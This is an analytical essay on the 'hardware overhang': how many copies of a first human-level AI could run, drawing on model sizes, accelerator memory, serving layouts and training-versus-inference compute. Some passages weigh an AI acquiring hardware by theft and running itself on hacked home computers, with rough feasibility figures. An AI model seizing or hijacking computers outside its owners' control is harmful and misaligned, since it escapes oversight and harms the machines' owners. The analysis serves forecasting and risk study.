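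Let h now be the least hardware on which the best software available at the time can produce a human-level AI, and let H be the hardware that the leading project has. As software improves, h falls, while H rises. The first human-level AI appears when the two meet. If h has been falling smoothly, H equals h at that moment, so the project can run only one copy (N = 1). This is true however late they meet, because developers who lack good software make up for it with more hardware until they succeed.

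For the delay to produce 1,024 copies, h must fall suddenly. A computer that could not produce the AI the day before the breakthrough must be able to do so the day after with about a thousandth of its capacity. If h falls smoothly instead, the number of copies starts at one and grows, though it may grow fast. If hardware capacity doubles every two years and better software halves h every year, there are eight copies after two years and about 1,000 after six and a half.

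Defenders of the overhang therefore need a reason for a sudden fall. One participant in the reading group suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike existing methods that it does nothing until it is complete. Bostrom describes a similar case in which one key insight eludes programmers for a long time, and AI then leaps from well below human level to far above it. The participant acknowledged that this reply explains the surplus hardware by a discontinuity in the software, which itself needs an explanation. Another comment was that single late insights rarely matter so much in large projects, and that nothing about intelligence makes them more likely in AI. Fodor thinks it grossly implausible that one insight would be enough, given about sixty years of slow but steady progress.

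Bostrom describes one mechanism, in which an AI has one part with special techniques for particular problems and another that reasons about anything. As long as the general part gives worse answers, the AI doesn't use them, so improvements to that part have no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system suddenly starts to improve. Developers who looked only at overall results might have kept the general part on very little hardware until then. But they could test it separately, and would have good reason to if they were trying to build a general AI. Fodor objects that the argument is circular, because the jump is rapid only if the general part is already improving rapidly.

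The history of AI since 2014 supports the critics. Developers found that larger neural networks trained on more text with more computing power work better, so they bought more hardware. According to Forethought, the effective computing power used in training, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Sandberg's evidence that hardware did little for AI describes an earlier period. The recent history also counts against a content overhang for text, since language models have been trained on the library of existing writing from the start.

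Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in a post from the day after *Hard Takeoff*, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one of the possible futures he listed, programmers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. The AI either already uses "huge amounts of available hardware" or makes poor use of more, so a hundred times as much hardware doesn't set off an explosion. Yudkowsky thought this less likely than a sudden change, and accepted that it would count somewhat against his view.

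Somebody may still find the missing insight, a method that needs a thousandth of the computing power of present neural networks. The data centres built for those networks would then be a far larger overhang than anything that existed in 2010. But this possibility is only a reason to think that an overhang could happen, whereas Shulman and Sandberg argued that late AI would probably bring one.

The other reply in the reading group is that a human-level AI can acquire hardware its makers never had, by earning money or by stealing. H in the formula then rises after the AI is finished, even if the makers had already used all their own hardware. The participant who suggested this thought it would apply to nine men in a basement but not to a government-funded Manhattan project. That seems broadly right, because a group with ten computers could increase its hardware a thousandfold by renting 10,000,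 while a project that already owned a tenth of the world's suitable hardware could increase it at most tenfold before somebody had to build more.

Fodor's objection also leaves out the hardware that becomes free when training ends, and it considers only hardware the developers own. A project can be at the limit of its budget while most of the world's computers are used for other things. If the project owns a thousandth of the world's hardware and needs all of it to run one AI, N is 1 for the project and 1,000 for the world. By AI Impacts' definition, this could already be an overhang, even with no delay in the software, if the rest of the world's hardware could run the AI and someone could divert it to that use.

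## The size of leading models and the hardware needed to run one

A project could run its AI on the rest of the world's computers only if they were the right kind of machine, which is premise 3. A neural network needs a machine with a lot of fast memory and fast links between its chips.

### Parameters and bytes

A model's file size is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a parameter can have any of 65,536 values. At 8 bits it has 256 possible values, and at 4 bits only 16. Rounding the parameters to fewer values, called quantization, makes the file smaller and usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

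Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and other long tasks, on 1 December. It is a convenient example because it comes in three precisions. TrustList's software directory entry, *Ergo*, lists its size as 1.1 trillion parameters.

| Precision | Calculation | Expected size | Published file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2.2 terabytes | 2.22 terabytes |
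| 8 bits | 1.1 trillion × 1 byte | 1.1 terabytes | 1.17 terabytes |
| 4 bits | 1.1 trillion × ½ byte | 550 gigabytes | 626 gigabytes |

The 4-bit file is larger than expected partly because the format stores a scaling factor for every block of 32 parameters. This adds a quarter of a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 584 gigabytes. Developers also tend to keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, these include the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. So K3's file takes up 1.56 terabytes, although 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each would need only 1.4.

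Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page shows that K3.1 Pro is the same size as its predecessor, K3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists V3 at 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek kept this size for R1 and V3.2 in 2025. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, but open models are a reasonable guide because they are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind.

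| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 and V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 20 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| GPT-5 (closed; an estimate) | unknown | 50 to 300 billion | unknown |

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 comes from an essay by Epoch AI on how many digital workers a company could run. If GPT-5 had the same ratio of total to active parameters as K3, it would have between 1.3 and 8 trillion parameters in total, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it does.

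All the open models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token, while the memory a replica needs depends on the total, because the next token may go to any of the experts. Between DeepSeek-V3 and K3, active parameters grew 2.8-fold and total parameters grew 4.2-fold, as developers used more memory to save arithmetic.

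### Why one chip is not enough

A disk can hold K3, but it is too slow to run the model from. The active parameters for one token occupy about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. Even DeepSeek's storage system, which peaks at 40 gibibytes a second per server, would take 1.2 seconds to fetch them, and the next token would mostly use different experts. The weights therefore have to be in the accelerators' own memory.

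Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 accelerators and has 13.4 terabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI. That is 186 gigabytes per accelerator, so K3's file fills more than eight of them. On the newer GB300, with 288 gigabytes per accelerator, the file needs six. Older chips hold much less. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) notes that DeepSeek served V3 on Nvidia H800s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A server with eight H800s has 640 gigabytes, which is too little for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits, since the model takes up 671.

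Each session also needs memory for its key-value cache. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), an analysis of how to plan such systems, uses a figure of 70 kilobytes per token for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2. At that rate, a session with 8,000 tokens of history takes up 560 megabytes, and one with 128,000 takes up 9 gigabytes. A hundred of the longer sessions would need more memory than the model's weights. Cache size per token varies a good deal between models. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, works out to half as much.

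Linking two machines can more than double the number of sessions they have room for, because the sessions share one copy of the weights. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on Nvidia desktop computers. Its weights take up 50 gibibytes at 16 bits per weight. One computer had room for the caches of 56 sessions of about 8,700 tokens each. Two linked computers, with the weights divided between them, had room for 187. Two computers that each held a complete copy would have had room for 112.

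Even if a single accelerator had enough memory for a large model, it would take too long to read the weights. With many sessions running at once, their tokens between them need nearly all the experts, so the time for one step, in which every session gets one more token, is at least

time per step = (weights + B × cache per session) / reading speed

where B is the number of sessions. For Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, the weights are 500 gigabytes and the cache for a session of about 8,500 tokens is 0.28 gigabytes. One GB200 accelerator reads 8 terabytes a second and would need 62 milliseconds just for the weights. A rack of 72 has each accelerator read its own share at the same time, and needs 0.87 milliseconds.

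With one session, the rack could in theory produce about 1,150 tokens a second. With 800 sessions, a step takes 1.27 milliseconds instead of 0.87, and the rack produces about 630,000 tokens a second. This is why, as found earlier, a replica can serve hundreds of workers with little more hardware time than it needs for one. At about 870 sessions, the rack has no spare computing capacity for reading new prompts, and extra sessions only slow down the others. If each session starts with 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, that limit falls to 130 sessions, according to Epoch AI.

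Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the chips achieved about 30 per cent of their rated reading speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds at every step. Part of the loss occurs because chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A replica therefore needs fast links between chips as well as enough chips.

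Hardware can read a prompt much faster than it can write an answer. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of them. Epoch AI calculates that an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond of a rack's arithmetic. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes at least 868 milliseconds, because the hardware has to read the weights again for each token.

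This difference affects which chips are useful. *Think Before You Grid-Search* compares Nvidia's H100 with the H20, which can do about an eighth as many operations for every byte it can read from memory. With 64 sessions running, writing output involved only about 11 operations per byte, so even the H20 was limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. Reading prompts involved around a thousand operations per byte, which put the H20 at a disadvantage. Ranking the two chips by FLOP/s would badly underrate the H20 for writing output, which is most of what a long-running AI worker does.

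### How DeepSeek and others lay out a model

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a layout that uses separate groups of accelerators for reading prompts and for writing output. The smallest unit for reading prompts is four servers with 32 accelerators in total. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from, so each accelerator holds eight, plus a duplicate of one of the busiest. DeepSeek changes which experts are duplicated about every ten minutes, as usage changes.

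The smallest unit for writing output is far larger, with 320 accelerators across 40 servers. Each accelerator holds one expert per layer. Of the 320, 256 hold distinct experts, and the other 64 hold duplicates and the shared expert, which processes every token.

The model can run on less hardware than this. The 320 H800s have 25.6 terabytes of memory between them, 38 times the size of the weights at 8 bits. DeepSeek chose the layout to get high total output while answering each user promptly. Each accelerator holds one expert per layer, so it has few weights to read at each step, and those weights serve many users.

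The benefit depends on having enough users. Each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts, so an expert receives on average one token in 32. DeepSeek reports that an expert usually processes up to 256 tokens at a time. About 8,200 sessions would have to be generating text at once to give every expert that many. With only 20 sessions, most experts would have no token to process at a given step. The others would usually have just one, so the hardware would read all of an expert's weights to process a single token.

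A later DeepSeek layout puts two routed experts and the shared expert on each accelerator. With 32 duplicate routed experts across the system, this works out to 144 accelerators instead of 320. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* uses this layout as a reference for running the same models on a Chinese system that links 384 Huawei accelerators.

One server can run a leading model if the user accepts a higher price per token. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) lists a single server with eight H200s as its hardware for DeepSeek-V3. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.1 terabytes, which leaves over 400 gigabytes for caches once the model's weights are loaded. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s for Kimi K2.5.

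The newest large models are designed for more hardware than that. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis. This too is advice about efficiency, and Moonshot AI's K3 page lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. DeepSeek has also divided the work further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes separate groups of machines for processing images, reading prompts and writing output, so an operator can add machines to whichever group is short of capacity.

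Running one copy of a leading open-weight model therefore takes about eight recent data-centre accelerators in one server, and running a large workforce of copies cheaply takes dozens or hundreds with fast links between them. In the formula N = Hku/h, hardware in smaller units than this adds to H but not to k. For example, a thousand offices with one such accelerator each have as many chips as 125 full servers, but none of the offices can run K3.

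### Home computers joined over the internet

An AI could in principle combine many small computers to run one copy of a large model. Sotala's estimate of the number of copies assumed that an AI would do this with hacked home computers. DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions allow a rough calculation of how well it would work.

The model has 61 layers, which average about 11 gigabytes each at 8 bits per parameter. 61 home computers with 16-gigabyte graphics cards could therefore hold one layer each. For each token, every computer in the chain sends the next one 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, this message is 14 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

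The chain is slow because messages take time to travel between homes. If the delay between one home and the next is 30 milliseconds, a trip round the whole chain takes 1.9 seconds, and the session's next token can't start until that trip is over. The session therefore gets about half a token a second, compared with 20 to 22 in DeepSeek's own service. A model that writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need more than four hours, while the data centre needs six or seven minutes. Faster graphics cards would hardly help, because nearly all of the time is spent waiting for messages.

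A slow chain of computers can raise its total output by working on other sessions while one waits, but memory limits how many sessions it can hold. Each card has about 5 gigabytes left after the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 needs 70 kilobytes per token, spread over 61 layers, so an 8,000-token session takes up about 9 megabytes on every card. About 540 sessions fit, and together they would produce fewer than 300 tokens a second. A single H800, a data-centre chip, produces 1,850 in DeepSeek's later layout, so the 61 home computers would do less than a sixth of its work, even on assumptions that are generous about upload speeds.

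Copying the data centre's layout, with different experts in different homes, would be worse, because each token would have to travel to the experts and back in each of the 58 mixture-of-experts layers. At 30 milliseconds each, those 116 journeys would take about three and a half seconds per token. In DeepSeek's data centre, where the links between servers carry 400 gigabits a second, the same journeys are fast enough to make the layout worthwhile.

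Home computers also get switched off. If each is available 99 per cent of the time, all 61 are available at once only 54 per cent of the time. An operator would need spare computers for every layer and a way to rebuild the caches lost when a computer goes offline.

Home computers are poor substitutes mainly because they are far apart. The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026), a post on a hobbyist site, reports that Ergo ran on eight Nvidia desktop computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each, or about a terabyte in total, which is enough for the 4-bit file. But those computers sat side by side and had fast network cards, and an AI that broke into a million homes would find few such clusters.

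Some ordinary servers are better targets. The machine in *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* had 2 terabytes of ordinary memory besides its accelerators, which is enough to hold K3. If that memory delivers 300 gigabytes a second, the server could generate almost six tokens a second for a single session without using the accelerators. This would be very inefficient, since a second session would mostly need different experts and slow the first one down. Still, some servers without accelerators could run a leading model, at about one slow session each.

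### Smaller and compressed models

Many more machines could run the model if it were smaller, and the simplest way to shrink it is to lower its precision. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of one language model. The 8-bit version needs at least 646 gigabytes of memory, and the 4-bit version needs at least 370. The 4-bit version needs more than half as much memory because only its experts are at 4 bits. Its average score across eleven tests was 78.19, compared with 78.95 for the 8-bit version. Scores fell most on two mathematics tests, by about 2.5 points each, and rose slightly on three other tests.

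Storing weights in fewer bits is a worthwhile trade, but the leading open models already do it. Moonshot trained K3 for 4-bit weights from the start of post-training, and the resulting file is 1.56 terabytes. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at best halve the file, and would leave only four possible values for each parameter. 问舟 (2026) notes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on K3.1 Pro, that being able to download a model is far from being able to run it. According to the report, the 4-bit weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and a single machine with consumer graphics cards can't run the model.

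Distillation can save much more. A developer has a large model write many answers and trains a small model to imitate them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models it had distilled from R1. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists one with 14 billion parameters, which takes up 27.5 gibibytes at 16 bits. R1 has 48 times as many parameters. At 4 bits the small model would need about 7 gibibytes, and many gaming computers could run it.

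Small models have kept improving since then, and some are also mixtures of experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from April 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer has to read only 1.5 gigabytes from memory for each token. A computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second could therefore generate more than 60 tokens a second. It would generate fewer than four with Ergo, if Ergo fitted in its memory.

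None of these small models is as capable as the leading models of its time. Raschka's figures set a lower bound on how long it takes for a model that fits on one consumer chip to match earlier leading models. Any downloadable model that fits on a consumer chip is an open-weight model, so on the same scores the lag for consumer chips can't have been shorter than the 93 days for the best open-weight model of any size. It is probably a good deal longer, because that model needs 1.4 terabytes.

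The lag also depends on the kind of task. Amazon tested Ergo and its rivals on a private set of very long tasks, the sort a digital worker would have to do without supervision. Ergo came first among the open-weight models with 20.5 points, but Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, the two were nearly level, with Ergo at 74.2 and Fable 5.2 at 75.2. A small model that matches last year's leader on short tests may still be much worse at long, unsupervised work.

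Distillation can't help on the first day, because the large model has to exist before a small one can learn from it. If the first human-level AI is a descendant of today's leading models, it will at first run only in data centres. Other machines will become useful months or years later, when compressed successors appear, so k in the formula starts low and rises. A missing insight of the kind Shulman and Sandberg had in mind could change this. If it allowed a human-level AI to fit in 16 gigabytes, home computers would be suitable immediately, with no need to join them together.

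### Arithmetic and the kind of machine

Epoch AI's essay on digital workers uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the processing power of a human brain. K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a session that writes 20 tokens a second uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about a 240th of the figure for the brain, and many gaming graphics cards can reach that speed. K3 isn't a human-level AI, and a human-level AI might be larger or have to write many more tokens for the same job. Still, the brain-based estimates don't seem to have underestimated the arithmetic needed.

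The overhang estimates left out requirements other than arithmetic. A gaming card with enough arithmetic for a K3 session has about a hundredth of the memory that the weights need. Such a card still counted toward the overhang in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's "hardware base", and in any estimate that divided the world's FLOP/s by the brain's. Bostrom did recognise that the type of machine matters when he compared an AI that runs on a personal computer with one that needs a supercomputer. Today's models fall between the two, because they need a server or a rack, which is too much for a household but well within the means of an ordinary company.

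Machines of this type are no longer rare, because companies have been buying them to run AI. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 accelerators by the end of 2025 to fill 48,000 racks of 72. These accelerators made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's supply of AI computing power. If the first human-level AI resembles current models, premise 3 is true of the computers in AI data centres but not of most of the world's computers.

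## Training compute compared with the compute to run a model

Companies use those data centres to train models and to run them, often on the same chips. This weakens one half of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, that there would be no room for copies at first if hardware were the bottleneck. That follows only if running an AI takes about as much hardware as making it, and running a neural network takes far less. A developer may need all its chips for months to train a model, and then be able to run a great many sessions on the same chips.

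### The size of the surplus

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for every token the model learns from, and writing takes about 2 for every token it produces. For a model with P active parameters and D training tokens, the training compute would therefore pay for

6PD / 2P = 3D

tokens of output, or three times as many tokens as the model learned from. The size of the model cancels out. A bigger model costs more to run, but it also cost more to train, in the same proportion.

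To turn this into a number of sessions, suppose that training took T seconds and that each session writes s tokens a second. If the same chips switch to writing and work just as efficiently, they can run

N = 3D / (T × s)

sessions at once. D/T is the speed at which the model learned, so N is three times the ratio of learning speed to working speed.

Older ideas of AI gave little reason to expect such a surplus. If the toddler-like AI in Bostrom's 2000 essay learned at the same speed as it later worked, D/T would equal s, and the hardware that trained it could run only three copies. Today's surplus is large because developers feed text to a model enormously faster than any one session writes it. Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning still seems right for uploads, which would not have this surplus unless turning a brain scan into a working program took a huge amount of computing.

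### DeepSeek-V3 as an example

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the main stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. With the whole cluster running, that is 1,301 hours, or 54 days, which agrees with the report's figure of 3.7 days per trillion tokens.

The cluster therefore processed 3.16 million tokens a second during training. At the same efficiency, it would generate three times as many, or 9.5 million a second. DeepSeek's users each get 20 to 22 tokens a second, so at 21 tokens a second the cluster could run about 450,000 sessions at once. One session at that speed would take 22,000 years to generate as many tokens as the model was trained on in 54 days.

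A server of eight H800s would ideally produce 37,000 output tokens a second, but in 2025 DeepSeek published an actual average of 14,800, which Atlas Cloud also reports.

| Basis of the estimate | Output tokens a second per server | Sessions on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the training speed | 37,000 | 450,000 |
| DeepSeek's servers for writing output | 14,800 | 180,000 |
| DeepSeek's whole service, including servers that read prompts | 8,600 | 105,000 |

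The difference between the first two rows arises because chips do less arithmetic per second when they write. During training, each chip carried out about 343 trillion FLOP/s. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak at 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so training reached 35 per cent of that. Writing 1,850 tokens a second takes only 137 trillion FLOP/s, or 14 per cent. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is higher, but using that peak would lower both percentages alike.)

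Training can process many tokens at once, as a model does when reading a prompt, because the whole text exists in advance. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out the work of relating each new token to earlier ones. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, LMSYS got 22,300 output tokens a second from a server of eight H100s. These chips have the same peak speed as H800s but better memory and links.

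Output in the last row is lower largely because the chips also have to read input. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that users sent 608 billion tokens in a day, of which 342 billion were already in a cache. The chips had to read the other 266 billion and write 168 billion. Counting both, each server processed about 22,000 tokens a second, or 60 per cent of the ideal.

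The service running some 93,000 sessions was about the same size as the training cluster. The cluster had 256 servers, and the service averaged 227 and peaked at 278, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Every night, when demand is low, DeepSeek moves servers from serving users to research and training.

The number of sessions depends a good deal on what they do. When SemiAnalysis ran R1 at 50 tokens a second per user, with eight tokens read for every one written, an H200 processed 982 tokens a second. About 109 of those were output, enough for only two sessions. At that rate, 2,048 H200s would run about 4,500 sessions, although H200s are better than H800s. Fast sessions that keep reading new documents use up most of the surplus that the simple formula gives.

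The surplus also shrinks if each copy has to learn for itself. V3 needs at least two servers of H800s to hold its weights, so 2,048 chips have room for at most 128 separate replicas. Learning from every token would also take more memory than only reading or writing, and about three times as much arithmetic per token.

Even so, a developer that uses all its hardware to train a model like V3 then has enough to run thousands of sessions at once, and perhaps a hundred thousand, even if the software was not delayed. Tom Davidson, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have all used this kind of comparison to estimate the number of human-level AIs.

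### What changes the ratio

Developers can enlarge the surplus by training a smaller model on more text. Under a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the best mix for a fixed amount of training compute is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this means a model with about 224 billion parameters trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, and the same compute could then generate 13 trillion tokens of output. The hypothetical model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, takes the same compute to train but could generate 30 trillion tokens with it. It would be somewhat less capable because its mix is not the best one. Many developers accept this because they expect to run the model a great deal. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter.

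Using only some parameters for each token has a similar effect. It reduces the compute per token equally in training and in writing, so the training compute is still enough to write about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. But it lets a developer train on more tokens with the same compute. If V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for every token, the same compute would have covered only 0.8 trillion training tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, and would have been enough to write 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 44 trillion.

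A developer that spreads the same training over a longer time needs fewer chips, so it has fewer available to run copies when training ends. If DeepSeek had trained V3 for nine months instead of 54 days, about 410 chips would have been enough, and they could have run about 21,000 sessions instead of 105,000. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, larger training runs would have to use more or faster chips, which would add to the hardware available for copies.

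Reinforcement learning makes training more like running a model, because the model writes many attempts at each problem. A program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning was a tiny part of DeepSeek-V3's training, since all of post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million accelerator-hours. Later reasoning models depend on it much more.

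In reinforcement learning, generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. Generation also uses less of the chips' arithmetic capacity, 14 per cent against 35 per cent for training at V3's rates. It would therefore take up about 45 per cent of the chip time if the developer trained once on every attempt. A developer doing this already runs many sessions of the unfinished model. When training ends, the number its chips can run only about doubles, which is a smaller change than it was for V3. Denain and Wu likewise assume much lower use of the chips' arithmetic capacity in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference.

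Long reasoning reduces the number of tasks a model can finish with the training compute, even though that compute would generate the same number of tokens. Suppose a model can answer a question directly in 1,000 tokens, or in 20,000 if it reasons first. At 21 tokens a second, the direct answer takes 48 seconds and the reasoned one takes 16 minutes. The cluster can still run about as many sessions, apart from the extra memory that longer histories need, but it finishes only a twentieth as many tasks. If only the reasoned answers are good enough to replace a human worker, the cluster can also do only a twentieth as many workers' jobs.

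### Buying performance with training or with inference

Instead of training a model for longer, a developer can use more compute to run a weaker one, letting it reason at length, search the web, or make many attempts and keep the best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 per cent, models with one level of training compute needed 111,300 tokens of inference, while models with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. If the less-trained models were also smaller, each token took less compute, so the difference in inference compute would be less than 14-fold.

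Epoch AI used this trade-off in an early analysis of how much compute developers should use for training and for inference. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating 30 trillion, so the company seemed to be using similar amounts for training and inference, which Epoch AI argued was not a coincidence.

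Suppose a developer plans to use 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to run it. If ten times as much training compute lets users get the same results with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer can use 10 units for each. The total falls from 101 units to 20.

The general rule follows from small changes. Let C be the compute for training and I the compute for all later inference, and suppose that 1 per cent more training saves α per cent of inference. The extra training costs C/100 and saves αI/100. It is worth doing as long as the saving is larger than the cost, so the cheapest plan is the one where

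C = αI

If α is 1, the developer should use equal amounts of compute for training and for running the model. If α is 2, training should get two thirds. The split is not very sensitive to α, since one kind of compute should be more than ten times the other only if α is above 10 or below 0.1. Epoch AI relied on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that each technique could typically cut one kind of compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

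The exchange works only over a limited range, which depends on the task. The survey found that letting a model make repeated attempts could make up for as much as a thousandfold reduction in training compute when answers were easy to check, but only about a tenfold reduction when they were hard to check. Programs that come with tests are easy to check, but most legal advice is not. Epoch AI acknowledged that inference could use most of the compute if developers had already used up every way of reducing the compute it needs, and that developers can't foresee how much demand there will be.

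If training and inference use roughly equal amounts of compute over a model's life, the owner of a new model could benefit from using spare hardware for either. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training and the same on inference. It could double its output by running twice as many copies, or by doubling the training compute so that each unit of inference achieves twice as much. Each option would use another 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing both would take twice as much compute as the original plan and produce four times the output. So an owner won't necessarily use all its chips to run copies, even if it wants as much work done as possible.

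### What developers use their hardware for

More recent evidence broadly supports an even split, but most of the compute on the development side doesn't go to training finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development, which includes training. Research and development had the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2025 at $16.3 billion, of which about $8 billion went to research and development.

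Anthropic spent a larger share of its computing budget on development. It reportedly spent 6.8 billion dollars on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI cites a report that it spent 4.1 billion on training its models, which would be about 60 per cent. These figures come from press reports of company finances, so they are less certain than DeepSeek's published numbers.

Before a developer trains the model it will release, it runs smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. To study this research and development, Denain and Wu looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. They compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models.

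| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5 billion dollars | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 million dollars | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 million dollars | 12.3 per cent |

The estimates are rough. Denain and Wu put the cost of one video model, which accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training cost, at between 5 and 51 million dollars. The table also measures spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave chips idle between runs, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the cost.

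DeepSeek's figures fit this pattern if its experiments were on a similar scale. Its service used 43,500 accelerator-hours a day. At that rate, it would use as much chip time in 64 days as the whole training of V3, and almost six times as much in a year. But the published figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments. If final training was between 10 and 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research and development, as at the three companies in the table, the total was between four and ten times the V3 figure, and a year of service would fall within that range.

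This changes where the hardware for the first copies would come from. If OpenAI's final training runs took a tenth of its research and development compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, they would account for only 5 per cent of all the compute it used that year. A single three-month run using all of that 5 per cent would occupy a fifth of the company's chips. Inference would already have half of the chips, so the chips freed when the run ended would increase the capacity for running models by 40 per cent. If the company also stopped all research, that capacity would be double what it was during the run.

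The version of the argument on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* emphasises the hardware that becomes free when training ends. At a developer like OpenAI, the larger source would be the hardware already running the previous model. The owner can load the new weights onto those chips and run many sessions without waiting for any training run to finish. V3's training cluster therefore shows that even a developer with no other hardware would have a surplus, but it is a poor guide to the total at a company that serves a billion people.

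### Fewer copies at first and more later

If the first human-level AI needs a lot of inference compute, few copies might be able to run at once. Suppose a model like V3 could do a professional's job only by writing 100 times as many tokens as it does in ordinary use, through long reasoning and repeated attempts. The 105,000 sessions on its training cluster would then do the work of about 1,000 professionals. If it needed 100,000 times as many tokens, the whole cluster would do the work of one professional, the situation Shulman and Sandberg expected when hardware is the bottleneck.

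Spending more on inference can also make the AI arrive sooner. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times as much inference often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. If that ratio holds, a hundredfold increase in inference would replace 10 to 100 times as much pre-training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at four to five times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, and a hundredfold increase takes about three years. A developer willing to pay for 100 times the inference could therefore have a human-level AI one and a half to three years before a model could do the same work without the extra inference, but could run only a hundredth as many copies.

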